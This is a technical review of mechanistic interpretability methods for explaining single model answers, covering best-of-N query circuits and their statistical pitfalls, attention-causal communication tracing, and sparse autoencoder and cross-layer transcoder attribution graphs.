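Wu and Barez tested BoN on 1,595 questions from nine MMLU subjects, 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, 1,000 IOI sentences and 1,000 arithmetic questions. In their main result, on MMLU, BoN's circuits reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges (1.3%) in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits found using scores from the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach the same level.

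The method also worked on larger models. Wu and Barez ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1,592,881 edges, with astronomy questions and multiplication problems. Circuits of 5,000 edges (0.3%) reached an average NDF of 0.4, while circuits found with single-prompt scores didn't reach that level even with 300,000 edges. BoN also beat single-prompt scores on IOI in GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million edges.

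A circuit of 5,000 edges is small compared with the model but far too large for a person to read. Wu and Barez acknowledge that even hundreds of edges are hard to inspect, and they have no automatic way to simplify a query circuit.

On the astronomy questions, finding and testing a circuit took an average of 132 seconds with nine paraphrases, compared with 9.5 seconds with the original prompt alone. The extra computing time alone doesn't explain the improvement. When EAP-IG uses only the original prompt but averages over 500 instead of 20 blends of the original and corrupted prompts, it takes 120 seconds and the circuits are no better.

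### Why not average the scores?

Wu and Barez also averaged scores over the ten versions of a question, much as capability circuits are found by averaging scores over many prompts. The resulting circuits were no better than those from the original prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging favours edges that matter for every version and can exclude edges that matter only for the original wording.

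This result is also evidence about why single-prompt scores fail. Wu and Barez suggest two reasons, that gradients are noisy and that individual scores can't capture how edges work in combination. If the noise were independent across paraphrases, averaging ten sets of scores would reduce it by a factor of about three, which should improve the circuits. They didn't improve, so either the paraphrases share much of their noise or the second reason matters more. BoN doesn't solve the second problem, but unlike averaging, it tests whole combinations of edges.

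The comparison isn't quite fair to averaging, though, because BoN gets ten attempts at each question and keeps the best, while averaging gets one. There are also other ways to pool scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found more faithful capability circuits partly by resampling the prompts many times and identifying edges with consistent scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, they filtered out edges whose scores kept changing sign. One could apply the same filter across paraphrases of a single question.

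### Is the best score partly luck?

BoN chooses the circuit with the highest NDF on the original prompt, and Wu and Barez then report that same NDF as the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". If the scores of ten circuits differ partly by chance, the highest score will tend to overstate how good its circuit is.

Suppose a mediocre circuit has a 10% chance of getting an NDF of at least 0.6 by accident. With ten independent circuits, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Circuits from paraphrases of one question aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

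Accidental matches are plausible because NDF depends on a single number for a single prompt. If the model's logit difference is 4 with the question and 1 without it, any circuit with a logit difference between 2.8 and 5.2 has an NDF of at least 0.6. Many sets of edges could land in that range for different reasons and leave it after a small change. Wu and colleagues give this explanation for the erratic single-prompt scores they found in GPT-2 Small, since each score tests the circuit on only one input.

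To reduce this problem, they give each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size. A circuit then gets credit only if the larger circuits built from the same scores also match the model. BoN instead picks a new winner at each size.

Wu and Barez also show that BoN's average NDF rises as they add paraphrases, with smaller and smaller gains. Neither result helps to show whether the gains reflect more than luck, because the highest score in a group can't fall when the group grows, and luck would also produce diminishing gains. For instance, if scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of one, two, five and ten scores would average 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.91.

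Despite this objection, Wu and Barez's results establish that small sets of edges can come close to the model's score on most of these questions, because each winning circuit produces the score they report. Choosing the best of ten is a reasonable way to look for such a set. It is unclear, though, whether the winner contains the edges that the full model relies on or just a combination that happens to give a similar score.

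### What happens without paraphrases

Wu and Barez ran three variants of BoN that create ten circuits without paraphrases, and tested them on IOI and the MMLU astronomy questions:

| Variant | How it creates the circuits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks all the edges at random | On astronomy, stays near an NDF of 0.2 until the circuits exceed 50,000 edges |
| Noise | Adds random noise to the original prompt's scores | Finds some small, faithful circuits on astronomy, but does worse than paraphrases |
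| Edge swaps | Replaces 10% or 30% of the original circuit's edges with random unused ones | Finds some small, faithful circuits on astronomy, but does worse than paraphrases |

The random variant rules out the simplest form of the objection, that any ten sets of 5,000 edges would include a good one. But it provides little evidence about whether luck matters among better candidates. In a random circuit of this size, nearly 99% of the edges into a typical component are corrupted, so the circuit's score probably stays close to the corrupted prompt's whichever edges are chosen. BoN therefore has little variation to select from. Scores vary much more among circuits made of high-scoring edges. For example, the two 5,000-edge circuits for the marketing questions missed the model's score in opposite directions.

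The noise and edge-swap variants are therefore more informative. They sometimes find small, faithful circuits, which means that randomly changing the scores and keeping the best result can produce some of BoN's gain. But paraphrases do better with the same number of attempts, so they seem to supply something that random changes don't.

The 30% swaps are a reasonable check on whether paraphrases help simply by producing more varied circuits. If each circuit swaps out its own random 30% of the original edges, two of them will share about 49%, which is a Jaccard overlap (the shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) of about 0.32. On IOI, circuits from different prompts also overlap by about 0.3, so the edge-swap circuits were about as varied, at least in the edges they contained. But they were still at a disadvantage, because random swaps remove good edges and add mostly useless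 ones. Wu and Barez also tried only two noise levels, and another level might have come closer to the paraphrases.

iBoN and BoN-CSM provide another clue. Nobody chose their circuits for having a high NDF at the new size, so their scores are less exposed to selection than BoN's. If the winning circuits had matched the model purely by accident, adding or exchanging a thousand edges should often have destroyed the match. Yet these circuits remained clearly better than those from a single prompt. They were also clearly worse than BoN's, which could be because BoN's scores are inflated or because the shortcuts choose edges less well. (The evidence isn't independent of the selection, either, since the shortcuts take their edges from BoN's winners and Wu and Barez test them on the same prompt.)

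### The edges that the circuits share

Wu and Barez ask whether BoN picks circuits that give the right answer by coincidence or finds variants of a common mechanism. For one randomly chosen IOI sentence, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the sentence itself, five from other sentences, and a capability circuit from scores averaged over 1,000 sentences. All seven contained the same 66 edges. The circuit from the original sentence missed another 23 edges that appeared in all six others.

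Chance can't explain this overlap. Two random 500-edge circuits in GPT-2 Small would share about 8 edges, and seven would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Across IOI sentences, query circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.3, both with the capability circuit and with query circuits from other sentences. Two 500-edge circuits with that overlap share about 230 edges.

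The overlap shows that the scores contain a consistent signal, which is good evidence that BoN isn't drawing from ten unrelated sets of edges. It doesn't show that selection works, because the losing circuits contain the 66 edges too. The winner's higher NDF must come from the edges that differ between the circuits.

The overlap also doesn't show that the 66 edges are essential. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. So a model can have several nearly separate sets of edges that are each sufficient for a task. The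 66 edges might keep appearing because EAP-IG consistently scores them highly, rather than because every working circuit needs them.

The model might also use the shared edges for many prompts and tasks, not just for this sentence or for IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for individual prompts share most of their heads and MLP blocks, but that circuits for different tasks do too, largely because they contain the same MLP blocks. Edges are more specific than components, and Wu and Barez show that the pattern of edge scores in the Llama model differs more between an IOI sentence and an exam question than between versions of the same question. Comparing the 66 edges with a circuit for an unrelated task would show how many of them are specific to IOI.

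These overlap figures all come from IOI, where the "paraphrases" are sentences built on the same pattern with different words, so they may not carry over to reworded exam questions. The closest evidence on real rewording comes from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied prompts that ask a model to rate something, such as how grammatical a sentence is. When the instructions were reworded, the new circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B always had a node overlap of more than 45% with the original ones, though the edges shifted. This suggests that rewording preserves many components but can change the edges between them, and a query circuit consists of those edges. Circuits can also change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Méloux and colleagues got an overlap as low as 0.086 by changing two settings of the scoring method.

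### A test that selection can't inflate

The usual remedy for circular analysis is to use one set of measurements for selection and report a separate set. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for capability circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They used EAP-IG to find many circuits of equal size for each of four tasks in pretrained models. They scored the circuits' faithfulness on 100 prompts, then measured how often the circuits gave suitable answers on another 100. For three of the tasks, a suitable answer was one that matched the model's own, even when the model was wrong.

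In 24.4% of the pairs compared, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts, but by only 1.1 percentage points on average. So faithfulness measured on 100 prompts is a usable but imperfect guide. BoN relies on a single prompt, which leaves much more room for error.

A circuit can still score well on new prompts because it works well with the corrupted values it receives from outside, which it would never receive in the intact model. Geng and colleagues took 100 cases in which the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness, and restored the model's own values on some of the edges outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. A good test of BoN should therefore change the corrupted prompt as well as the original.

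Query circuits are harder to test in this way because each is supposed to explain only one prompt. But there are at least three measurements that BoN doesn't use when it picks a winner:

- **Unused paraphrases.** GPT-4o could write ten more versions of the question, which nobody uses to find or choose circuits.
- **Another corrupted prompt.** For the sarcoidosis question, this could be the same case history with a different disease instead of "Which is the most possible answer?"
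- **The wrong options.** NDF averages their logits, so one could check separately whether the circuit ranks them as the model does. This needs no new prompt.

The test would run all ten circuits on these measurements and compare the winner with the nine losers. If the winner had won by luck, its score should fall to about the losers' average. If it had captured more of what the model does, it should keep most of its lead. The losers are needed because the winner's score could also fall for other reasons. The model may process a new paraphrase somewhat differently, and a new corrupted prompt changes what the circuit has to explain, but both should lower the losers' scores too.

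The noise and edge-swap variants should go through the same test. If only the paraphrase winners kept their lead, this would be strong evidence that paraphrases help to find the right edges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that the risk of a spurious explanation grows with the range of candidates. As a further control for this kind of research, it recommends running the whole search on a network with randomized weights. If BoN also reached an NDF of 0.6 in a randomized model, the score would be weak evidence about what the real model had learned in training.

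Other researchers have also kept the best attempt from a circuit search but checked it differently. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 Small, ran it several times for each task, and kept the most faithful circuit. Khadka then checked whether the circuit contained the heads that earlier research had identified, whether removing it from the model destroyed the behaviour, and whether random circuits of the same size failed. Wu and Barez ran versions of the last two checks but could not run the first, because exam questions have no published circuits to compare with.

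The gender-bias experiment comes closest to testing the winning circuits on something other than NDF. Removing features found in the highest-scoring circuits reduced the bias more than removing those found in the lowest-scoring ones. This suggests that choosing by NDF isn't just luck on short sentences like "The doctor said that". But the experiment compares the best of ten circuits with the worst, and a comparison with a typical circuit would show more directly what selection adds. The 1.3% result comes from exam questions, where the winning circuits still need a test of this kind.

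## Tracing why attention heads look where they do

An edge in a query circuit can show that one attention head feeds another, but not what it passes on or why the second head attends to one token rather than the others. For many prompts, the main thing to explain is why a head attends where it does. For example, Lieberum and colleagues found heads in Chinchilla that attend to the text of the correct option, but couldn't establish why.

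*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced attention-causal communication (ACC), a method for tracing why a head attends to a certain token. The method looks for a small set of earlier components, and a small set of directions in the residual stream, such that the head wouldn't have attended to that token if those components hadn't written in those directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined the method as ACC++. Both versions need only a single forward pass, and neither needs a corrupted prompt or a replacement model.

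### What an attention score is made of

A head reads from a source token and writes to a destination token. If *s* and *d* are the residual stream vectors at these two tokens, the head gives the pair a score:

*S*(*d*, *s*) = *d*ᵀ Ω *s*

Ω is the head's query-key matrix, the product of the matrices that compute its queries and keys. The head divides its scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which turns them into attention weights that add up to 1. A source token gets a large weight only if its score is high compared with the other tokens' scores.

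Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, writes Ω as a sum of simple parts, which also splits the score into a sum:

Ω = Σₖ σₖ *u*ₖ *v*ₖᵀ

*S*(*d*, *s*) = Σₖ (*d* · *u*ₖ) σₖ (*v*ₖ · *s*)

Each part pairs a direction for the destination, *u*ₖ, with a direction for the source, *v*ₖ, and σₖ is the strength of the pairing. A part contributes a lot only if the destination token has a large component along *u*ₖ and the source token has a large component along *v*ₖ. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits up the query and key weights differently, describes an example. One part of an early layer's query weights responds strongly to verbs like "is", but it affects the model only where an earlier token has a matching key.

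Because the destination vector is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score splits further into one contribution for each component and direction. Franco and colleagues call a component's output along one direction a candidate signal. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 pairs of directions, and a head in layer 9 (counting from zero) has 118 earlier components, including the embedding, so there are 7,552 candidate signals at the destination. The source vectors split in the same way.

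(Many models also add a bias to queries and keys or rotate them according to the token's position. ACC++ builds these adjustments into the token vectors, so that one matrix per head is still enough.)

### Removing signals until attention drops

Suppose a head at the end of an IOI sentence can attend to five tokens, including "Mary" and "John", and has only two pairs of directions. One pair responds to any name, and the other only to a name that hasn't been repeated. Two earlier components, head A and MLP block B, have written to the final token.

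Head A's output has a component of 1 along the destination side of the "unrepeated name" pair, the strength of the pair is 2, and the vector for "Mary" has a component of 1 along the source side. This signal therefore adds 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 to the score of "Mary". The full set might look like this, with scores already divided by the constant:

| Signal | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to each other token | Share of the attention on "Mary" |
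|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, unrepeated name | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Block B, any name | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Block B, unrepeated name | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Head A, any name | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

With these scores, "Mary" gets 91% of the attention. The last column is computed with integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG also uses. ACC++ gradually raises all the scores from zero, where every token gets 20% of the attention, to their actual values, and adds up how much each signal contributes to the attention on "Mary" as they rise. The first two signals both add 2 points to the score of "Mary". But block B's signal also adds 2 points to "John", the token with the next-highest score, so it contributes only half as much to the attention on "Mary" as the other signal.

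ACC++ then removes signals in order of this contribution until the attention falls below a threshold. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times the attention each token would get if it were split equally, which is 50% for five tokens. Removing head A's "unrepeated name" signal lowers the attention on "Mary" from 91% to 57%, and then removing block B's "any name" signal lowers it to 37%, so the explanation consists of these two signals.

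The original ACC avoided the softmax. Franco and Crovella's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines "relative attention" as a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. ACC looks for the fewest directions that add up to this total, then, separately, the fewest components. In the example, the relative attention on "Mary" is 5 − 2.5/4, or 4.375. Every contribution is positive, so ACC would need both directions and both components to reach the total. In real heads, negative contributions can make a smaller set enough, but the example shows why ACC tends to keep more than ACC++.

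Removing signals cumulatively helps with redundancy, which is a problem for methods that corrupt one edge at a time. If two heads send the same signal, ACC++ can include both because it keeps removing signals until the attention drops.

The set that ACC++ finds isn't always the only one or the most informative. In the example, removing both "unrepeated name" signals instead would give "Mary" and "John" equal scores and leave "Mary" with 45% of the attention, which is also below the threshold. This pair of signals better explains why the head attended to "Mary" and not "John". ACC++ misses this pair because it removes signals in a fixed order. Franco and colleagues use this shortcut because finding the smallest set exactly is hard.

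### From one head to a circuit

To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the answer's logit. It finds the signals that drive each head's attention, traces them to the heads that sent them, and repeats the process for those heads. Each node is a component at a particular token position, and for a head, the node also records which token it attended to. A head that has different functions at two positions appears as two nodes, whereas the graph that Wu and Barez use would merge them.

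Franco and colleagues report these average sizes for IOI circuits:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Tracing a prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for the two small models, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

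A person could read through 215 edges, but not the 5,000-edge circuits that Wu and Barez found for exam questions. But the two numbers measure different things. Wu and Barez require a circuit to reproduce the model's score when every other edge is corrupted. ACC++ requires only that removing the signals would have lowered the attention of the head that received them. It calculates this inside that head, without rerunning the rest of the model.

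Franco and colleagues also checked whether the signals affect the answer. Intervening on them changed IOI performance more than intervening on random signals, even though it barely changed the residual stream vectors. The circuits overlapped with published ones about as much as the original ACC's did. This is good evidence that the signals contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show that the circuit alone can produce it.

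ACC++ spares researchers the difficult choice of a corrupted prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one clue as such a prompt can. It in effect compares the head's attention with equal attention to every token, so its circuits also include signals that any similar prompt would produce. For the sarcoidosis question, an ACC++ circuit would probably contain many signals that only help the model reply with a letter.

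### Do the directions correspond to concepts?

ACC++ assumes that the directions from the decomposition are the ones the model uses to represent features, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this assumption in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The head's strongest pair of directions lined up with those two features. When the model had 100 features, 40 of which mattered to the head, each of the 20 relevant feature pairs lined up with its own pair of directions. They also proved that such alignment occurs under certain conditions.

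The true features of a real model are unknown, so the researchers tested the directions indirectly. If the directions match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a token. In the heads of Pythia-160M that matter for IOI, one to four directions were typically enough to account for the relative attention. This concentration developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions. So the directions are special to the model, but they aren't necessarily concepts a person would recognise. In the toy model, some features also had to share directions when there were more features than dimensions in the head.

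Some concepts may also need many directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a concept, compare queries and keys that match on it with ones that don't, and find the part of the query-key space where the difference lies. In the heads they studied, a category such as fruit took up one dimension, while the identity of an object that a prompt places in a box usually took up nine or ten. ACC++ might divide such a concept among several signals, none of which would be easy to describe on its own. But Lee and colleagues' method requires choosing the concept first, and the concepts they chose left part of the attention scores unexplained.

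To label the signals, Franco and colleagues took all those from 100 IOI prompts and searched a collection of ordinary text for the pairs of tokens that matched each signal best. One language model wrote a short description based on the top 40 examples. A second model then saw 20 of these examples mixed with 20 random ones and judged which ones fitted the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones:

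| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals tested | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the judge | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and descriptions of sparse autoencoder features reached 0.76 in earlier research. The other median scores suggest that the judge typically accepted about 17 of the 20 top examples and 8 of the 20 random ones in GPT-2 Small, and about 16 top examples and 12 random ones in Gemma-2 2B. Many descriptions are therefore so broad that they also fit random text. "Interpretable" here means that a description does better than chance, and Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive but not conclusive. They used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the circuits they discuss in detail, and didn't test those labels the same way.

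### The same head with different inputs

ACC++ produces a circuit for every prompt, so researchers can compare circuits across thousands of prompts. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced those that each model completed correctly. They grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap, counting an edge as shared only if it also used the same direction in both circuits.

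In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening clause. The wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small groups by wording and showed little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern cleanly. The groups were harder to see when the researchers compared only which components the circuits contained, so part of the difference lies in what the components send each other.

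Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a name mover in the original IOI circuit, appears in both of the model's groups of circuits. Franco and colleagues compared the head's inputs in the most typical circuit from each group. The combined signals pointed in partly opposite directions at the final "to" and were nearly unrelated at the source tokens.

Their labels suggest a reason. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. A head in layer 8 writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover then attends to "Kelly". This can't work in a sentence where Justin and Daniel are introduced in that order and Daniel gives something to Justin, because the recipient is the first item. There, the name mover relies on more general signals about parallel structure. In both circuits, the same five MLP blocks produce most of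 the signals that mark the recipient's name as a proper noun.

The measured difference between the signals doesn't depend on their labels, but the explanation does. The "second item" label is a plausible reading of texts such as computer code in which "y" follows "x". A direct test would be to remove this signal and check whether the model gets worse mainly at sentences in which the recipient comes second.

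### The same task in four languages

The researchers also translated IOI sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language. But when the researchers took directions into account, the circuits split first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits split only by language. So a component can take part in the same task in two languages while receiving different signals in each.

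Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated with how much the languages differ in syntax (r = 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B) and in ancestry (r = 0.88 and 0.84). This is weak evidence because there are only six pairs, and four other measures of language distance showed no significant correlation in Gemma. Related languages also share more words, which might explain the pattern without any deeper similarity in how the model processes them.

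### Explaining attention through pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues also break the attention score into a sum, but each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at the destination and one at the source. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. Combining this sum with a measure of how much each head carries from one feature to another lets the researchers identify the important heads and then examine why those heads attended where they did.

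In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their earlier method showed only that the answer came from the "Sally" token. With the new method, they found two interactions that make the relevant heads attend to this token, one that matches names in general and one that matches names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku predicted other typical names for aunts. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect, which suggests that some heads normally compensate for others.

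In another example, the answer depends mostly on where attention heads attend. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Both answers depended on similar features at "banana", but different heads carried them. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph of only which features fed the answer would not have shown this mechanism.

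Features have more specific descriptions than most ACC++ signals, and these interventions test those descriptions directly. But the method requires trained autoencoders for every layer, and anything they miss goes into an unexplained error term. It also explains each token's score separately, so a researcher has to work out by hand why other tokens received less attention. ACC++ accounts for this competition between tokens automatically, because it calculates each signal's effect on the whole set of attention weights.

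The number of terms can also become a problem. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of possible interactions between two tokens grows with the square of the number of features, and that several interactions may matter at once. Kamath and colleagues also found that their diagrams greatly simplified what the heads were responding to.

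### Where the trace stops

The size of an ACC++ circuit depends partly on the threshold. Franco and colleagues chose multiples of an equal share between 1.5 and 2.5 after looking at how attention weights are distributed, and used 2.5 for the English IOI circuits and 1.5 for the multilingual ones. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and they have no general rule for setting it. (At 2.5, the threshold is above 100% for the first two tokens of a prompt, so no head there can count as attending to anything.)

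A more serious gap is that ACC++ can identify an MLP block that sent a signal but doesn't trace what caused the block to send it. In one example, Gemma-2 2B reads an English sentence that ends with "a book and a card", followed by an unfinished French translation, and supplies "carte". ACC++ finds two heads that attend from the French article to "card". These heads don't appear in the trace for "lettre", the runner-up, so they help explain why the model chose "carte". But they supply only about 19% of the direct contributions to the logit of "carte", while four MLP blocks, where the trace ends, supply 67%. An MLP block also sends a crucial signal that the trace leaves unexplained when the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

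ACC++ also explains only where a head attends, not where the information it copies came from. These can have different causes, because the features that attract attention to a token needn't be the ones the head copies from it. This matters most for factual recall, where early MLP blocks may have added the answer to the subject's vector before any head reads it.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, try to fill these gaps with UNPACK, a method that also needs only one forward pass. It works backwards from the answer and divides the credit for it among earlier components, including those that activated individual neurons in an MLP block. It can also trace a head's queries, keys and values separately. In GPT-2 Small, it gave the recipient's name the most credit in 97 of 100 IOI prompts and recovered three known connections between heads, including whether each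 ran through a query, key or value. But dividing credit doesn't show what would happen if a component were missing. The researchers also evaluated these traces only on IOI, where the answer is already in the prompt and no MLP block has to supply a fact.

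## Tracing one answer through learned features or single neurons

A query circuit treats each MLP block as a single node, so it can't show which fact a block supplied. Each block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. An edge from the block carries the sum of these contributions. Attention heads are also coarse nodes, since a single head, such as a name mover head in GPT-2 Small, can respond to different signals on different prompts.

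Researchers can get finer units by studying single neurons or by training a second network to split the model's computation into learned features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

### Learned features

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over several neurons.

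A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It converts a vector *x* from the model into a much longer list of feature activations, *z*, and then tries to rebuild the vector from the list:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c* to make the SAE rebuild *x* accurately with few active features. The function *f* keeps activations from going below zero. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), *z* is often at least 32 times as long as *x*. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly.

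An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks and trained them on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

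Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and if each layer has its own transcoder, each one needs a separate feature for that concept. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace the whole chain.

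### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features led to an answer on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build one in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each head attends, how the model rescales the stream at each layer, and which CLT features are active.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the CLT's features, and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed. Where the features fail to reproduce a block's output, add the missing part back as an "error node".
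3. Calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the logits.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group features that do the same job on this prompt into "supernodes", by hand.

The third step is simple because fixing the attention patterns and the rescaling turns each feature's input into a sum:

*p*ₜ = Σₛ *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the total input to the target feature, *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature, and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the direct connection between them on this prompt. Each term of the sum is the weight of one edge. Token embeddings and error nodes also add terms.

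Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those leading into each node so that they add up to 1. They put these shares in a matrix *A*. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. For example, if a Texas feature supplies half the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies a fifth of the input to the logit, the path has a strength of 0.1. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence of each node on every other:

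*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

(*I* is the identity matrix.) The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features. In one prompt, the model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated them as one.

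### Testing a graph

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change the activations of a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Researchers used a graph of learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". The graph contained one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The test supports the separate routes, but not an exact account of what they do.

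These interventions are also a less demanding test of the graph than they might seem. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, which almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on another feature will match the graph. Only the indirect effects, including the effect on the answer, test whether the graph is right. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer much, so the researchers usually push them to negative values instead. They also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

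In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed, without first picking out an interesting mechanism. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, so they are a fairly good guide to which features matter in the original model.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

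Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of various sizes on Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. These are the figures for the largest:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Errors in one layer affect the next. When the researchers replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLP blocks with CLT features without correcting the errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's only 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier tokens is probably higher.

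An attribution graph avoids this problem by adding the errors back, so its output matches the original model's exactly. The outputs would match however poor the features were, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement works like the original. The errors also leave gaps in the explanation, because an error node has no inputs and no label. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

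Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

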